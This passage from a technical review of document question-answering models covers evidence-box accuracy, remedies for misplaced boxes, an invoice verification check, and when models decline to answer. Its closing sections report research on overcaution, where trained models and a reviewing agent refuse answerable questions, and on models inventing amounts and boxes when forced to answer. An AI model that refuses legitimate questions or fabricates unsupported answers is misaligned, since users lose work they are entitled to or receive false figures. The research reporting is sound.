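The misplaced condition should test blank boxes and boxes on believable lines separately, since people probably respond to them differently. It could also vary how far the box is from the right line. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for comparing correct explanations only with deliberately misleading ones, when real explanations can be wrong to different degrees.

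Every document should appear in every condition, but each participant should see it only once. Otherwise, the effect of an easy page could be mistaken for the effect of a helpful box, which may have happened with the logic puzzles. Participants should be able to open the full page, and the software should record whether they do and how long they take. Asking them to correct the answers they reject would show whether a misplaced box only slows them down or leads them to enter a wrong figure.

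A blank box is a better reason to doubt an answer from CoExVQA than one from a general-purpose model, so researchers should also test the effect of the instructions. They could give half of the participants an accurate description of the model and the other half no description.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the one for CoExVQA. It would need about 290 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in how often people accept them. If each person checked 40 documents and 30 percent of the answers were wrong, each would judge 12 wrong answers, with four for each of the two box positions and four without a box. That would require at least 73 participants, and probably more than 100, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. Testing blank boxes and believable lines separately would require even more.

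## Trials of remedies

Indrehus and colleagues tried to improve CoExVQA's boxes with a penalty on size, some hand-drawn labels and a larger dataset. Other researchers have used a separate component to find the answer region, or trained models to decline to answer when they have no evidence.

### Smaller boxes

Indrehus and colleagues trained the crop version on DocVQA with five different weights on box size.

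| Weight on size | Weight on overlap | Accuracy | Coverage | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 334 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 19.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

If a reference region fills 0.2 percent of the page, a box with an area ratio of 334 covers about two thirds of the page. The crop usually contained the answer but hardly enlarged the text, which probably explains the accuracy of only 0.27. Boxes with ratios near 2 mostly missed the reference region. Their mean coverage of 0.10 implies that at least 80 percent of them covered less than half of it.

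The size penalty alone can't explain the results, because the other weights changed too. When its weight doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, the boxes got slightly larger. In both of those runs the size weight was a tenth of the overlap weight, and across the five runs the area ratio follows that proportion better than it follows the size weight itself. The two runs with the smallest boxes also had the heaviest weight on the answer loss, which may have hurt the network's ability to locate text.

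Runs with two other networks give a cleaner comparison. Here only the size weight changed, from 0.02 to 0.05.

| Network and training data | Area ratio | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct-Large, DocVQA | 15.3 → 8.2 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.36 |
| Pix2Struct-Large, 20% of PFL-DocVQA | 9.2 → 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Donut, 20% of PFL-DocVQA | 13.8 → 6.7 | 0.67 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.30 |

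The boxes shrank by about half each time, and accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points. On DocVQA that looks like a reasonable trade-off, since a user would have half as much text to search. But a small box that misses the answer is more likely to be empty or to contain only one wrong line.

### Hand-drawn labels

The researchers drew boxes by hand for 200 training and 100 validation examples to test whether the OCR-made reference regions were limiting the model's performance. Retraining with the same settings and random seed raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.38 and ANLS from 0.43 to 0.48. They conclude that label quality is not the main limit on performance.

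The test is too small to support that. Two hundred examples are about half a percent of the training set, and at the error rate found in the manual check, only about 15 of them would have had a box in the wrong place. Fifteen corrections are unlikely to raise accuracy by four points, and the gain could be a chance difference between training runs. If the scores came from the 100 hand-labelled validation examples alone, the gain would be four answers. The comparison gives only answer scores, so it doesn't show whether the boxes moved.

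Relabelling all 37,000 training boxes would take about 300 hours at 30 seconds each. Having people check only the pages where the answer matches more than one line would take less time, and string matching is most likely to pick the wrong copy on those pages.

### A larger and more uniform dataset

The biggest improvement came with PFL-DocVQA, where the crop version's mean IoU rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Indrehus and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, but the runs on a 20 percent sample suggest that the use of only invoice pages matters at least as much.

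| Network | Training data | Coverage | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct-Large | DocVQA | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Pix2Struct-Large | 20% of PFL-DocVQA | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Pix2Struct-Base | DocVQA | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Pix2Struct-Base | All of PFL-DocVQA | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The sample has at most 67,000 questions, less than twice as many as DocVQA's training set. Yet the larger network's coverage rose by 0.33 on it, nearly as much as the smaller network's rose on the full dataset. So most of the gain in coverage seems to come from the invoices being easier. The rest of the data may have helped tighten the boxes, given the IoUs of 0.26 and 0.47, though the two networks aren't strictly comparable.

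With about 18 pages per provider, a model can learn that a particular company prints its total at the bottom right. A box placed this way will often be correct, but it could land on blank paper when the company changes its template. Scoring boxes separately for familiar and new providers, as Tito and colleagues did for answers, would show how much of the improvement carries over to new providers. Training on a PFL-DocVQA sample the same size as DocVQA would separate the effect of uniform pages from that of more data.

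### Finding the region after the answer

Chen and colleagues kept the answering model unchanged and added a second model, DocExplainer, to find the answer region. DocExplainer takes the page and the answer and predicts the four edges of a box. It uses SigLIP2, an existing network that encodes images and text, and the researchers trained only the layers that combine the two encodings. Because DocExplainer needs no access to the answering model's internals, it also works with proprietary models.

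DocExplainer raised the mean IoU on BoundingDocs from 0.011 to 0.175 for SmolVLM's answers and from 0.048 to 0.188 for Qwen's, but searching the OCR text for the answer reached 0.405 and 0.494. Chen and colleagues point out that the search has an advantage on BoundingDocs because every answer appears on the page. They want a tool that also handles answers that don't appear there, but they didn't test DocExplainer on such answers.

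The training loss may explain some of the misses. For each edge it is

loss = ½ · (predicted position − correct position)²

as long as the difference is below 1, which it always is when positions run from 0 to 1. Suppose the answer appears twice, at 0.2 and 0.8 of the page's height, and either copy is equally likely to be the labelled one. Choosing one copy has an expected loss of 0.09. The midpoint has an expected loss of 0.045, so the network learns to put the box halfway between the copies, even if there is nothing there.

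Venna, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *M3Grounder*, build the locator into the answering model and mark evidence pixel by pixel. As the model writes, it adds a marker after each part of the answer that needs evidence. A separate segmentation network turns the model's internal state at that marker into three masks, for the phrase, its line and the surrounding block. The training loss has four parts:

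loss = a · L_text + b · L_mask + c · L_bleed + d · L_nesting

L_text trains the wording, and L_mask compares the masks with labelled pixels. L_nesting keeps the phrase inside the line and the line inside the block. L_bleed penalises any part of a mask that spills past the text, whereas CoExVQA's box losses do not penalise blank paper in itself. L_bleed does not penalise a mask on the wrong line, because that line is also text, so only L_mask can correct that error.

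The published results for *M3Grounder* compare it with general-purpose models on its own benchmark of 5,000 questions and on DOGR-Bench, an outside benchmark.

| Model | DOGR-Bench (F1) | Own benchmark (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 35.8 | 60.6 |
| M3Grounder-Q | 73.3 | 79.0 |

On M3Grounder's own benchmark, fine-tuning alone closes nearly three quarters of the gap between Qwen's score and M3Grounder's. On DOGR-Bench it closes less than a fifth, so the separate segmentation network probably accounts for much of the rest. These scores don't isolate the effect of the bleed penalty. *Switching Heads and Softening Tokens* (2026) uses a similar approach, with a model that alternates between writing text and predicting boxes through a separate output trained on IoU.

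### Accurate boxes that explain nothing

DocExplainer's box depends only on the page and the answer, as does a box found by text search. It can help a user find the answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

M3Grounder's masks are more closely tied to the answering model, since they start from its internal state. But the model has access to the whole page and writes each part of the answer before the mask for that part exists, so the answer need not depend on the marked pixels.

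A better locator can make a wrong answer more convincing. If the model gives the subtotal instead of the total, the locator can put a neat box around the subtotal. CoExVQA, by contrast, can answer only from the region it boxes, but its boxes often miss the answer.

The two approaches could be combined by cropping the region that an accurate locator finds and having a second model read only the crop. CoExVQA's decoder reached an ANLS of 0.87 when it received the reference region, so reading only the crop need not lose much accuracy. The second model's answer could come only from the crop, the question or its training, and a difference from the first answer would be a reason to check the page. Hormazábal and colleagues do something similar in EaGERS, where they black out the rest of the page and question the same model again.

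### A check on one invoice

A simpler check needs only OCR and one more run of the model. Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal of 400.00, tax of 80.00 and a total of 480.00. When asked for the total, a general-purpose model answers "480.00" and gives a box.

1. Run OCR on the page and collect the words inside the box. If there are none, flag the answer.
2. Compare the answer with those words. CoExVQA's matching thresholds can serve here: a similarity of at least 0.82 for words and 0.95 for digits.
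3. Cover the box with white and ask the question again.

If the box is on the subtotal, step 2 compares the digits 48000 with 40000. One digit in five differs, so the similarity is 0.8 and the comparison fails. A number with one wrong digit can reach the 0.95 threshold only if it has at least 20 digits, so invoice amounts must match exactly. Comparing the values as numbers would be better still, because it would account for the decimal point and accept "480" for "480.00". The threshold for words is looser, so "Jensen" and "Jansen", which score 0.83, would pass as the same name. Nourbakhsh and colleagues warn that surface similarity can also mishandle dates and currencies.

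The combined results have different meanings.

| Text in the box | Answer with the box covered | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not worth asking | The box is misplaced, or OCR missed the text |
| 400.00 | Still 480.00 | The box is on the wrong line, and the model didn't need that line |
| 400.00 | Changes | The model may have added the subtotal and the tax |
| 480.00 | Changes | The model probably read the total from the box |
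| 480.00 | Still 480.00 | The model may have added the other amounts, found another copy or known the answer already |

The first row skips step 3 because covering blank paper doesn't change the page. The result in the last row will be common with totals, which a model can often work out from the rest of the invoice. Printing a different amount over the total, such as 493.00, would be more informative, because a model that relies on that line should then answer "493.00".

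For CoExVQA, step 3 should use the blank-crop control described earlier, because the model would choose a new box if the page were covered. CoExVQA's validation runs were already 94 percent slower than ordinary Pix2Struct's because it crops the page and encodes it a second time, and a blank crop would add another pass.

These checks don't show that the answer is right. If the model answers "400.00" with a box on the subtotal, it passes the first two steps, and covering the box will probably change its answer, just as it would if the answer were correct. The user can spot the mistake only from the word "Subtotal", so they should see the whole line.

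The check also raises false alarms, because OCR may find nothing in a well-placed box if the text is handwritten or poorly scanned. OCR matching failed on 7.4 percent of DocVQA's validation questions, so the check could flag a similar share of correct answers with well-placed boxes.

Calculated answers, such as the energy gap in the CiteVQA example, fail step 2 because they aren't on the page. A "yes" is rarely on the page either, and a "no" may match an unrelated abbreviation. For these questions, covering the box is more useful than comparing text. A person should check tick boxes, because both steps can fail on them. OCR may miss them, and an empty one can look much the same to the model when covered.

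### Declining to answer

When the region gives no support, a system can decline to answer. *EidosDoc* (2026) describes a question-answering system for semi-structured documents that returns "Not enough information" without calling the language model if its search finds no evidence. When the evidence is weak, either a confidence threshold or GPT-4o determines whether the system answers. On questions with insufficient evidence, the system declined 98 percent of the time with the threshold and 94 percent with GPT-4o. CoExVQA could similarly skip the decoder whenever the crop is blank.

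General-purpose models are much worse at recognizing unanswerable questions without careful prompting. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took questions about long documents, made 689 of them unanswerable, for example by hiding the evidence or altering a table, and left 837 answerable. They tried an ordinary prompt, a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, and a second agent that reviewed each answer.

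| Model and setup | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second agent | 85.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 2.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5, warning | 53.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, second agent | 69.4% | 55.8% |

The warning reduced accuracy only slightly, while the second agent rejected many good answers. Asking GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and discarding answers rated 3 or lower, worked about as well as the warning. With this cut-off, GPT-5 declined 58.6 percent of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 61.7 percent of the answerable ones. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same benchmark, so it may work less well on others. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may decline more readily.

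With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 86.4 percent of questions when the evidence was missing, but only 37.6 percent when the document contradicted itself. By analogy, a model should decline more often when the answer region is blank than when it contains a believable but wrong line.

Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, found the same weakness by changing the questions instead. They swapped a detail such as a year for another from the same document, so that the question looked sensible but had no answer. Swaps with details from the page in view were the hardest to detect. The best of 12 models handled about 60 percent of the questions correctly, which required declining to answer on every page or group of pages. Under this demanding rule, a model that correctly declined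 on 90 percent of pages, independently, would succeed on only 59 percent of five-page documents. Telling the models that a question might have no answer and adding the OCR text both helped. *InSight-doc* (2026) reports that a system that gathers visual details as it works is also better at recognising insufficient evidence, especially with low-resolution pages.

The output format matters too, because a model can't decline to answer if the format doesn't allow it. *PhantomFill* (2026) tests this by asking the same question in free text, in a form that accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in a form with required fields. Software that extracts invoice data often uses required fields. Requiring a total and four coordinates for its location can lead the model to invent an amount and a box.

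Ahmed and colleagues changed the training rather than the prompt. They trained models on the same mix of correct, black and wrong images as in their tests, teaching them to decline unless the image was the correct one. The share of invalid images that models treated as evidence fell from 45 to 88 percent to between 3 and 18 percent, and to zero for black images. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same subject area. General training in refusal didn't have the same effect. For CoExVQA, the equivalent would be to train the decoder on blank crops and crops of other lines, with "no answer" as the target.

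The trained models also decline to answer when the evidence is there. Across four training runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, this happened with 3.5 to 25 percent of valid images. If 50 of 1,000 invoices lacked a purchase order number and the same rates applied, an ordinary model would invent a number for 23 to 44 of them, and a trained model for 1 to 9. But the trained model would also unnecessarily send 33 to 238 of the other 950 invoices to a clerk.

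Declining to answer because of a bad box makes more sense for CoExVQA than for a general-purpose model, because CoExVQA loses only lucky guesses by declining when its crop is blank. With a model like Qwen3.6-Plus, rejecting every answer without accepted evidence would discard many correct answers. For such a model, it would be better to keep the answer, search the page for it and tell the user that the new box came from the search.
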